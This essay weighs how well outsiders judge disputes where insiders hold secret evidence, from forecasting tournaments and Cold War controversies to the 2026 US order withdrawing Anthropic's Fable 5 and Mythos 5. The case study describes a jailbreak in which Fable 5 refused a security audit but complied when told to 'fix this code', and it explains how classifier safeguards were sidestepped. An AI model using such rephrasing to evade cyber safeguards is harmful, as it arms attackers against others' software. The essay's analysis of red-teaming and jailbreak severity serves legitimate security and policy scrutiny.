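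From 2010 to 2015 IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, also ran a forecasting competition, the ACE programme, for people outside the classified network. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, by researchers who took part, explains that IARPA picked five university and industry teams to find better ways of forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Its volunteers, who included Elaine Rich, a pharmacist quoted in The Washington Times (2014), entered probabilities and did not have to trade. The project trained them to use base rates and resist common biases, put some of them in teams, and gave extra weight to the forecasts of those with the best records, whom it called superforecasters.

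The tournament graded forecasts by the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the probabilities someone gave and what happened:

BS = (1/N) × Σₜ Σᵢ (fₜᵢ − oₜᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, fₜᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome i of question t, and oₜᵢ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% that a president will leave office by June, and so 30% that he will not, scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if he leaves and 0.98 if he stays. Answering 50% every time scores 0.5, and a wrong forecast made with 95% confidence scores 1.805, close to the worst possible score of 2. The rule therefore rewards people for being confident only when they have reason to be. Since volunteers could change their forecasts, the organisers scored each day's forecast and averaged the scores over the life of the question,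 which favoured those who were right early.

The well-known claim that the amateurs beat analysts with access to secrets by 30% began as a leak. On 1 November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, relying on an unnamed participant, wrote that the top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average analyst with access to intercepts and other classified material. He added that access to highly classified signals intelligence did not necessarily improve accuracy. By April 2014 NPR had repeated the figure, and *The Washington Times* had repeated it from NPR. The agencies never denied it, but nobody has published the data behind it.

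The published study, by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues, compared the classified market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The market's average score was 0.23 and the project's was 0.15 (lower is better), a 34.7% improvement when calculated from unrounded scores. Both did much better than guessing. A forecaster who was equally confident on every question would match the market's score by giving about 66% to the outcome that occurred, and the project's by giving about 73%. The difference is real, though smaller than "35% better" may suggest.

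Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, have tried to clear up the confusion between the two figures. Fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so his column cannot have been based on the finished study. He may have seen results from the year before, but they do not know whether he did. They also concede that there are no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst.

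Oliver, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Goldstein's study pooled the answers of everyone who had responded to the project's surveys, not just the superforecasters, who were only a fraction of them. This undermines the popular account of the study, but it makes the result more encouraging for ordinary outsiders, at least when someone combines their answers well.

Some of the volunteers' advantage may have come from how the project combined their forecasts. It was testing several formulas, and the comparison used one of the best. The classified market also had few traders, a common problem in small markets, so its prices could stay wrong for a long time. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviewed the evidence in 2022, found that when the project ran an ordinary market of its own, the volunteers did only about as well as the analysts.

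That result is better evidence about the value of secret information than the 30% figure. Both groups used the same kind of market, but only one could read intercepts, and it had no visible advantage. However, people were not randomly assigned to the groups. Analysts tend to specialise, and some may have been forecasting outside their field. Perhaps they were weaker forecasters and the classified information made up the difference. Measuring the value of access would require giving classified material to a random half of a group of forecasters, and no such trial is public.

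*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared two forecasting methods while holding access to classified information constant. Readers assigned probabilities to the written forecasts in 41 intelligence reports covering more than 30 regions, and the classified market's prices were more accurate than these probabilities. A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is* (2019), pointed out that people who choose to enter a market probably like numerical forecasting and are good at it. Analysts are also accountable for the reports they write, which may make them more cautious. A cautious analyst who says "likely" about things that almost always happen will score worse than a bolder one with the same knowledge.

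Even with these objections, the tournaments give some support to the view that how people use evidence can matter as much as whether it is secret. Insiders may find that hard to accept, since in experiments on what Travers and colleagues call the secrecy heuristic, people gave more weight to information when they believed it was secret. The agencies made little use of either the market or the volunteers' forecasts. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that the market had been cited in only 10 to 20 finished estimates over its lifetime, and none of the 25 people they interviewed knew of any attempt to put the volunteers' forecasts into a report. The interviewees mostly blamed bureaucratic politics (60%) and decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities (56%). Only 8% blamed the difficulty of using the tools.

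The questions limit how far the result extends. IARPA could ask uncleared volunteers only about matters it was willing to mention in public, and could score only events whose outcome became known. That rules out questions such as whether a hostile state has hidden a laboratory under a mountain. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment acknowledged in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that his forecasters add little when there isn't much public information, as when leaders act on classified data.

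Within those limits, forecasting now takes far less work. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time in September 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) describes one such system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and watching Vatican newsletters for the pope's travel plans. It estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take its author, a skilled forecaster, a week. A small newspaper or campaign group can now afford the kind of open-source forecast that once took a team of experts.

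### Three disputes that evidence later settled

The following cases were hand-picked. They became famous because people argued about them in public and evidence eventually emerged, and one is included because a distinguished outsider got it wrong. They can show how outsiders succeed and fail, but not how often. The intelligence agencies' own record is no easier to measure. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, note that many officials think critics generalise from a handful of intelligence failures, and that nobody can check this because the agencies do not systematically score their estimates.

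**Yellow rain.** In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using poisons made by fungi as weapons in South-East Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft dropping a yellow substance that made people ill and killed some, and a laboratory had found fungal toxins on plant material from Cambodia. The US government kept much of its intelligence secret but published the laboratory findings, and samples of the yellow spots reached outside scientists.

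Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longstanding opponent of biological weapons, examined the spots with several colleagues, including Thomas Seeley, an expert on bees. The spots consisted largely of pollen from local plants, and the grains had lost their protein, as happens when bees digest pollen. The team concluded that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave the nest in large numbers to defecate in flight. In 1984 some members of the team went to Thailand and experienced one of these showers. Chinese scientists had published the same explanation in 1977 for yellow spots that had alarmed villagers in Jiangsu.

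US officials had suggested that the Soviets put the pollen in deliberately. This explanation became hard to defend as other governments' laboratories failed to find the toxins. In 1987 Meselson and two co-authors used declassified documents to show, in *Foreign Policy*, that the US government's own investigators in Thailand had been unable to corroborate the refugees' stories. The outsiders were right about the yellow spots, but they did not prove that nobody had attacked the Hmong with chemicals. A few scholars still think someone did, and the US government has never withdrawn the accusation.

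In April 1979, an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. US intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, which would have meant the Soviets were breaking the treaty against biological weapons.

This time Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible. Anthrax occurs naturally in the region's livestock, and people catch it from infected meat. In 1988 he helped bring Soviet doctors to the United States to present their account, and he still found it credible. The CIA had consulted him in 1980 and he had seen some of its material, so he was not wholly an outsider. But he lacked the medical records, which the KGB had confiscated, and relied on what the Soviet officials chose to tell him.

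The evidence became available only when the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson took a team to the city that summer. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue and notes from 42 autopsies, which showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist on the team, interviewed families to find out where each victim had been in the first days of April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, and sheep and cattle had died further along the same line. Weather records showed a wind from the north just before the outbreak. Meselson and his colleagues published a map of these locations in *Science* in 1994 and concluded that the laboratory was to blame.

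The US agencies had therefore been right about the cause for more than a decade before Meselson, the best-known outside expert, agreed with them. He deserves credit for collecting the evidence against his earlier view. His mistake was to accept an explanation because it was biologically possible, even though the people offering it controlled every record that could have contradicted it. The most important secrets were in Sverdlovsk, and neither caution nor an American security clearance could make up for not having them.

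During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army fired Patriot missiles at the Scuds that Iraq launched at Saudi Arabia and Israel. President George H. W. Bush told workers at the factory that made the Patriot that it had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it engaged. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and former Pentagon adviser, doubted this, and he and his colleague George Lewis examined television news footage of the engagements frame by frame. They saw Patriots exploding in the wrong place and Scud warheads continuing to the ground, and found no clear case of a Patriot destroying a warhead.

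The Army objected that an apparent miss on television footage might be an illusion, because the camera recorded about thirty frames a second and the missiles moved tens of metres between frames. The Defense Investigative Service also told Postol that an article he had written from public sources contained secrets, which put him in an awkward position because he held a security clearance. But by April 1992 the Army had reduced its claims to success against about 70% of the Scuds in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. A general also explained to Congress that President Bush's word "intercepted", which anyone could have asked about when he first used it, meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky.

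In September 1992 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, which had access to the Army's records, reported strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of Patriot engagements in the Gulf War. A panel of physicists under the American Physical Society later rejected the main objections to Postol and Lewis's video analysis. Postol and Lewis were right that the official figures were far too high, but nobody knows the true success rate because the Army did not collect the data needed to measure it. Secrecy gave insiders surprisingly little advantage in this case, since the auditors found that much of the evidence the public had taken on trust did not exist.

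The critics in these disputes had advantages that most members of the public lack. Meselson and Postol were scientists at leading universities with experience of government work, and they also needed specialist colleagues, money and years of effort. Newspaper readers who doubted the Patriot in 1991 were right too, but they had no good way of knowing it.

### Forecasts of AI, and estimates of what went into it

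Outsiders have forecast AI progress rather badly, even though developers publish many test scores and predictions about public benchmarks are easy to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of several groups against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, a writer on AI who had been more bullish than most, also marked down his own forecasts.

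| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers (median, December 2024) | AI solves an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054 | Autumn 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
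| The *AI 2027* scenario | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year, annualised, in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI company leaders | Various advances within six months | Mostly within six to 18 months |

The superforecasters did poorly on AI despite their success in geopolitics. Elections and ceasefires have long histories that provide base rates, but the pace of AI progress had recently changed, and Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last. Many of his own forecasts split the difference between the old rate and the new one. He also misread what steady progress looks like on a test scored out of 100. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, and so does a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster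 who has seen a score go from 2% to 4% should expect a score of 10% to rise next to about 20%, not 12%.

Forecasters could have avoided most of the errors in the table without secret information. *AI 2027*, a scenario written outside the companies, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the speed it described. Todd says his forecasts improved after he used public data to correct his two mistakes. Still, access to unreleased models may have helped company leaders. When METR gained inside access to Anthropic, it found a speed-up that its own staff had not expected, and Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still reasonably have argued that the pace had barely changed.

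This scorecard has limits as evidence of poor judgment. Todd chose which forecasts to include, and nearly all of them concern the same underlying trend, so a forecaster who misjudged that trend once would miss on half a dozen questions. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, which change slowly and which governments measure publicly.

Outsiders erred in the other direction when they estimated the computing power used to train the models. On 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had earlier published a correction after Anthropic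 told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The way one estimate went wrong is instructive. Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, explained his revision in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. He had worked backwards from prices and likely profit margins to the cost of running the model, and from that to its size, about 650 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers used for each piece of text). He then assumed about 120 tokens, or fragments of text, of training data for each parameter. A standard rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the parameters times the tokens:

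6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (120 × 650 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶

His revised guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (450 × 10⁹) × (60 × 450 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.73 × 10²⁶

The total has fallen by a factor of four, although neither assumption was wildly wrong. The formula squares the number of parameters, so overestimating it by 44% roughly doubles the total, and doubling the training data per parameter doubles it again. Nesov derived the number of parameters from another guess, about how efficiently Anthropic used its chips. All of these assumptions were reasonable, but Anthropic had published none of the figures.

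Readers have only Anthropic's word for the new figure, which covers most but not all of the year's models. Nesov thinks the largest probably took more computing power. But the error matters because several proposals for international agreements would police AI by monitoring large amounts of computing power. backslashN argued that these proposals look weaker if frontier models need so little of it. Nesov replied that this depends on how much the most dangerous capabilities require.

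Outsiders could count chips and read test scores, but they couldn't see how much more the companies were getting from each chip. That may well be why they both underestimated progress and overestimated compute. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms, the methods by which companies train their models. As an example of how this affects what outsiders can infer, he says that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical results in the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because a later stage had improved them.

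### Which questions public evidence can answer

The record suggests that an outsider judging an AI deployment decision should begin by asking who controls the evidence. If officials withdraw a model because it can find a particular kind of software flaw, competent outsiders can test whether rival models find it too, and neither the government nor the developer can prevent them. They can also check whether a published success rate measures what its authors imply. Their forecasts of public events, such as whether a court will suspend the withdrawal order by March, deserve about as much weight as an agency's.

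Outsiders do much worse when one party holds all the evidence and has an interest in the answer. Examples include how often attackers got past a model's safeguards last month, which the developer's logs record, and what a particular hostile group is planning. In such cases, an innocent explanation that fits the known facts, such as tainted meat for the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, deserves little confidence until someone without that interest has seen the records. Outsiders do moderately well at estimating hidden quantities, often getting within a factor of several. That is accurate enough to show that a company is training large models, but not which side of a legal threshold a particular model falls on.

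A critic who says that a decision was wrong is usually also making a claim about what would have happened otherwise, such as that there would have been fewer attacks if the company had held the model back. Forecasting tournaments do not score such claims, because the alternative never takes place. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that the systems of about a year ago did significantly worse when asked how one event would change the chances of another. Researchers have yet to measure how well current systems answer such questions. Officials with clearances may know more about the attackers, but they have not seen what would have happened under a different decision either.

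## The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Critics of the US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could test rival models, but they could not check what intelligence agencies had told officials. The order lasted 18 days, and evidence that emerged towards the end bears on both sides' initial claims.

### Two versions of one model

Anthropic's Mythos models can find previously unknown flaws in software and link them into working attacks. In April 2026 the company gave the first of them only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that would use it to repair their own systems. On 9 June it released a successor to Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, and released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with much stronger ones.

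Anthropic expected those safeguards to fail sometimes. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the safeguards rely partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch an exchange and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Because classifiers make mistakes, the company set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone might therefore get a forbidden request past the classifiers and still receive nothing useful to an attacker.

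Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their unpublished report, described the method in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the site of Luta Security, the company she founded. The researchers asked three Anthropic models to check for security problems in open-source code with known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. When they told it to "fix this code", it did, and they turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs, in several manual steps. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Fix this code*, so an attacker could make the same request to look for weaknesses in other people's software.

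Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), it reached the White House almost by accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy did so the same day, but also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's best models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which did not name them.

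### The order

Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details.

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

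Lutnick gave no basis for finding the restrictions necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story. He warned in general terms that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the regulation he cited addresses that same danger, so the warning told Anthropic very little about the facts. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order calls the regulation an odd choice because it is specific to military-intelligence uses by a defined set of users. Lutnick's order applied to every foreigner, including allies. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn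 on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### The government's case

The government had still given no official explanation six days after the letter, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). The government's account comes from a presidential adviser's post on X, anonymous officials, and a congressional hearing in July.

The adviser was David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council and formerly led the administration's work on AI. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account, in which a partner trusted by both sides found a way around the barrier between Fable 5 and the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused.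 Officials then imposed the controls reluctantly, he said, and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had repaired the flaw. Sacks found the refusal inconsistent for a company that says it puts safety first and had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that if people could now operate a cyberweapon, the bypass was clearly serious.

Sacks said he believed this account after talking to people inside and outside government, so it was secondhand. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue. An administration official countered that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release.

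An official also answered the objection that other models could do the same thing, telling Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the Amazon researchers' modest results hardly mattered, because the researchers had shown that the safeguards on a uniquely dangerous model were weaker than Anthropic thought, and somebody with worse intentions might get further.

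The administration had other reasons to worry about Mythos. It had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, but Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to *The Washington Post*, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic says it quickly cut off the company when asked. Other news accounts named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a further suspicion, from one unnamed source, that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic responded that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its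 conversations about the jailbreak.

Mythos found weaknesses in classified US computer systems within hours during a government exercise, an official told the Associated Press, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). The official did not say that it had exploited them. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had briefed him that the model broke into "almost all" of the agency's classified systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems*. Finding a weakness falls well short of breaking in, so these are different claims. Either would help explain officials' alarm if they had the results before 12 June.

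The fullest testimony came from Jeffrey Kessler, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls. His prepared statement to a House committee on 14 July, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), asked for more enforcement staff and did not mention Anthropic. Lawmakers raised the matter, and S&P Global reported his answers. He said the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal sign-off to send a company an "is informed" letter. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns beforehand, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

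Kessler also called the restrictions a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler was describing what the law requires, and officials from several departments may well have consulted one another informally. But a formal review would have given outsiders more reason to believe the evidence was strong.

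### What the outside experts said

Moussouris's post was the first detailed public account of the Amazon report. Anthropic had sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She was well qualified to judge it. She sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, set up the Pentagon's first programme for paying people who report security flaws, and spent years helping to renegotiate an international export-control agreement whose wording had accidentally covered defensive security work.

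In her view, the researchers had found no real bypass. Defenders constantly ask models to repair code, explain the repair and write tests for it, so Fable 5 was doing what it should. She argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse at defence. Capable models from other countries behaved the same way, and US export controls could not reach them.

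On Sunday 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls. Counts of its signatories differ because people kept adding their names. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 that evening, Kahn about 100 on Monday, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) nearly 150 on Tuesday. According to SC Media, when the letter had 126 signatories, they included at least 26 current and former chief security officers and a former NSA official who had been responsible for the agency's AI policy.

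The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and the Chinese open-source model Kimi 2.7 could do what Amazon had reported. Stamos was more specific with Axios about what he thought had worried the White House. He said Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept", code showing that an attacker could use a flaw, but only the Mythos versions could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. He also said nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole of Linux, a widely used operating system, and ask it for every security bug.

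Few of the signatories can have seen the evidence. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper and were staking their reputations on the belief that, whatever it contained, it could not justify the harm to defenders. Their signatures are therefore good evidence of what the competing models could do with a piece of code, which they knew from daily work. They are much weaker evidence of what Amazon had found, and 150 signatures are not much better than 40 for that purpose, because the signatories were relying on the same few descriptions.

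SC Media reported that two security specialists criticised the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the government's order, accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities that they had previously presented as a threat. Zack Korman thought the letter contradicted itself, and pointed out that most defenders would never get access to Mythos anyway. Ottenheimer's complaint is the more damaging, because if experts describe a model as alarming in April and ordinary in June, officials have some reason to wonder which description was right.

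### How the controls ended

The two sides negotiated in Washington for two weeks. Chris Fall, the head of CAISI, held technical meetings there, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the company's work with the government to address the risks had "yielded significant progress". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

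On 30 June, Anthropic published the results of its own tests. Three models it rated less capable than Fable 5 (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7) could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tried could do this too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

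These results support what the signatories had said two weeks earlier about uplift, but they come from the company with the most to gain. Other researchers could not fully repeat them without the code and prompts in Amazon's report. The results show that eight models can match what Fable 5 produced on this occasion, but not how much further a determined attacker could have pushed the same trick, which was the officials' other worry. The order made that harder to find out, because most outsiders could not test Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July.

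Anthropic also trained a new classifier to recognise the technique, and says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also makes Fable 5 flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so outsiders cannot work out whether the added protection justifies the extra false alarms.

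The new classifier counts partly against both sides' predictions. Moussouris had said that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, but Anthropic blocked the reported technique in about two weeks. She was right that a fix would hinder defenders somewhat, and titled a later post "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders". Sacks was right that Anthropic could do something about the bypass, but the fix took about two weeks with the government's help, so the company could not have made it in 90 minutes.

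According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's specialists thought well of the safeguards Fable 5 had when Lutnick ordered the restrictions. However, this opinion reaches the public through Anthropic, which chose what to relay and had just finished negotiating with CAISI's parent department. Someone could also admire the safeguards and still support the order, if the danger lay in Mythos itself or in who was using it.

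### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak has to be before a company or a government should act. Amodei treated this one as narrow, Sacks treated it as serious, and neither could appeal to a common measure. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

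| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user gets well beyond what existing tools allow | Low, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | The technique works for many different attacking tasks | Uncertain; it found several flaws but exploited only one |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works at the first or second try, with little skill | Mixed; the prompt was trivial, but the later steps were manual |
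| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known | Low at first, high once the press had printed it |

The scores in the last column are a rough application of the criteria, not Anthropic's. Based on these scores, the scale would have narrowed the argument without ending it. Outsiders can check capability gain and discoverability with public models and a search engine, but they need access to the model to check breadth. The proposal does not say how to combine the four scores or which total would justify a recall. The companies drafting it also sell the models it would be used to judge, so a government that adopted it would need to set its own thresholds. Even so, an official who had to fill in such a table before writing to a company would have to state what the jailbreak added to existing tools, which Lutnick's letter did not do.

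### An expert picked by one side

An obvious weakness of Moussouris's review was that Anthropic picked her. A company that wants to discredit a report can look for an expert likely to agree, and her experience of badly written export controls made her a natural critic of this one. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison 2026), but it could still have chosen her for her likely views. A company could also show a report to five people and publicise only the one who agreed with its position. Moussouris believed that no other outsider had read this report, which makes that less likely.

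Selection matters less for her description of what the researchers typed, because Amazon and the government knew what was in the report and could easily have contradicted her. A false description would also have harmed her more than it helped Anthropic. Selection matters more for her opinion that the behaviour was harmless, because another expert could have read the same pages and been more worried. She also described the result gently, writing of scripts that tested the repairs, whereas Anthropic later acknowledged code that demonstrated an exploit. These may be the same thing, since testing a repair often means trying the attack it should stop. But a reader who had only her post would have missed the part most likely to alarm an official. A second expert, chosen by Amazon or the Commerce Department, would probably have mentioned it.

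The administration reportedly discounted Moussouris for another reason. A source told Axios that Anthropic had enlisted an expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", and that praise for her from Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity chief whom President Trump had fired, had made matters worse. Kahn identifies the expert as Moussouris and suggests that choosing her may have helped bring on the export controls. In Axios's account, however, the administration took offence after the shutdown. If so, the choice could have hardened officials' attitude but not caused the order.

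People who cannot check testimony often have to judge it by the witness's sympathies. The public could not check Moussouris's account, so it had some reason to ask about her interests, though the fact that Anthropic selected her was more informative than her politics. Officials who could get the report did not need to rely on her sympathies, because they could compare her account with the text and ask their own specialists whether she was right. By dwelling on her politics, they also gave outsiders a reason to doubt their motives. Some observers already suspected the administration of punishing Anthropic for its earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, an accusation Sacks denied. None of this shows that the decision was wrong, but an agency that wants the public to trust evidence it cannot show should answer critics on the evidence.

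### What outsiders could judge

**Uplift** was easiest for outsiders to judge because they knew roughly what the jailbreak did and could try rival models. Within two days they reached the conclusion that Anthropic's longer tests later supported. But their confidence should have been limited to the technique described. Even Zvi, one of the order's harshest critics, acknowledged this limit in *The Once And Future Fable #2*. He thought the White House was unlikely to be right about the threat, but wrote that nobody could rule out the possibility before verifying the technical claims, and that the company would be wrong on some future occasion.

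Outsiders could also judge much of the procedure, because the two sides' accounts overlap. Less than a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and Lutnick's letter. The letter contained no technical findings, and no interagency review preceded it. The public still can't tell whether Amodei refused to fix the bypass or only asked for time and details, which affects how much blame he deserves. Even Zvi thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued its case afterwards. That is a reasonable rule for a short suspension, and Anthropic could have followed it without conceding that the order was justified.

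On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The members asked whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models, which tests the decision was based on, whether officials had given the company the facts and a chance to respond, and what would persuade the department to relent. They needed no classified information to identify these gaps, and they offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary.

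**Proportionality** was harder to judge, but outsiders could partly judge it by comparing the order with the reasons reported for it. A jailbreak of Fable 5 was a reason to restrict Fable 5, but a weaker reason to take Mythos 5 from vetted partners, who already had a version with fewer safeguards. Chinese access to Mythos would have been a reason to restrict Mythos but, as Zvi pointed out, not Fable. Officials may have had both reasons in mind, or may have distrusted Anthropic so much that they wanted everything offline until it cooperated. Neither possibility would explain why allied governments and Anthropic's own engineers also lost access, except that the legal tool Lutnick chose left little room for distinctions.

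Outsiders could not judge the intelligence, including any evidence that a hostile service was using Mythos. The way the order ended offers a clue to what worried officials. Mythos 5 returned first to US organisations only, which fits a worry about foreign access, while the government let Fable 5 return after Anthropic changed its classifier, which fits a worry about the jailbreak. But officials who had overreacted might also have lifted the order in stages to avoid admitting it.

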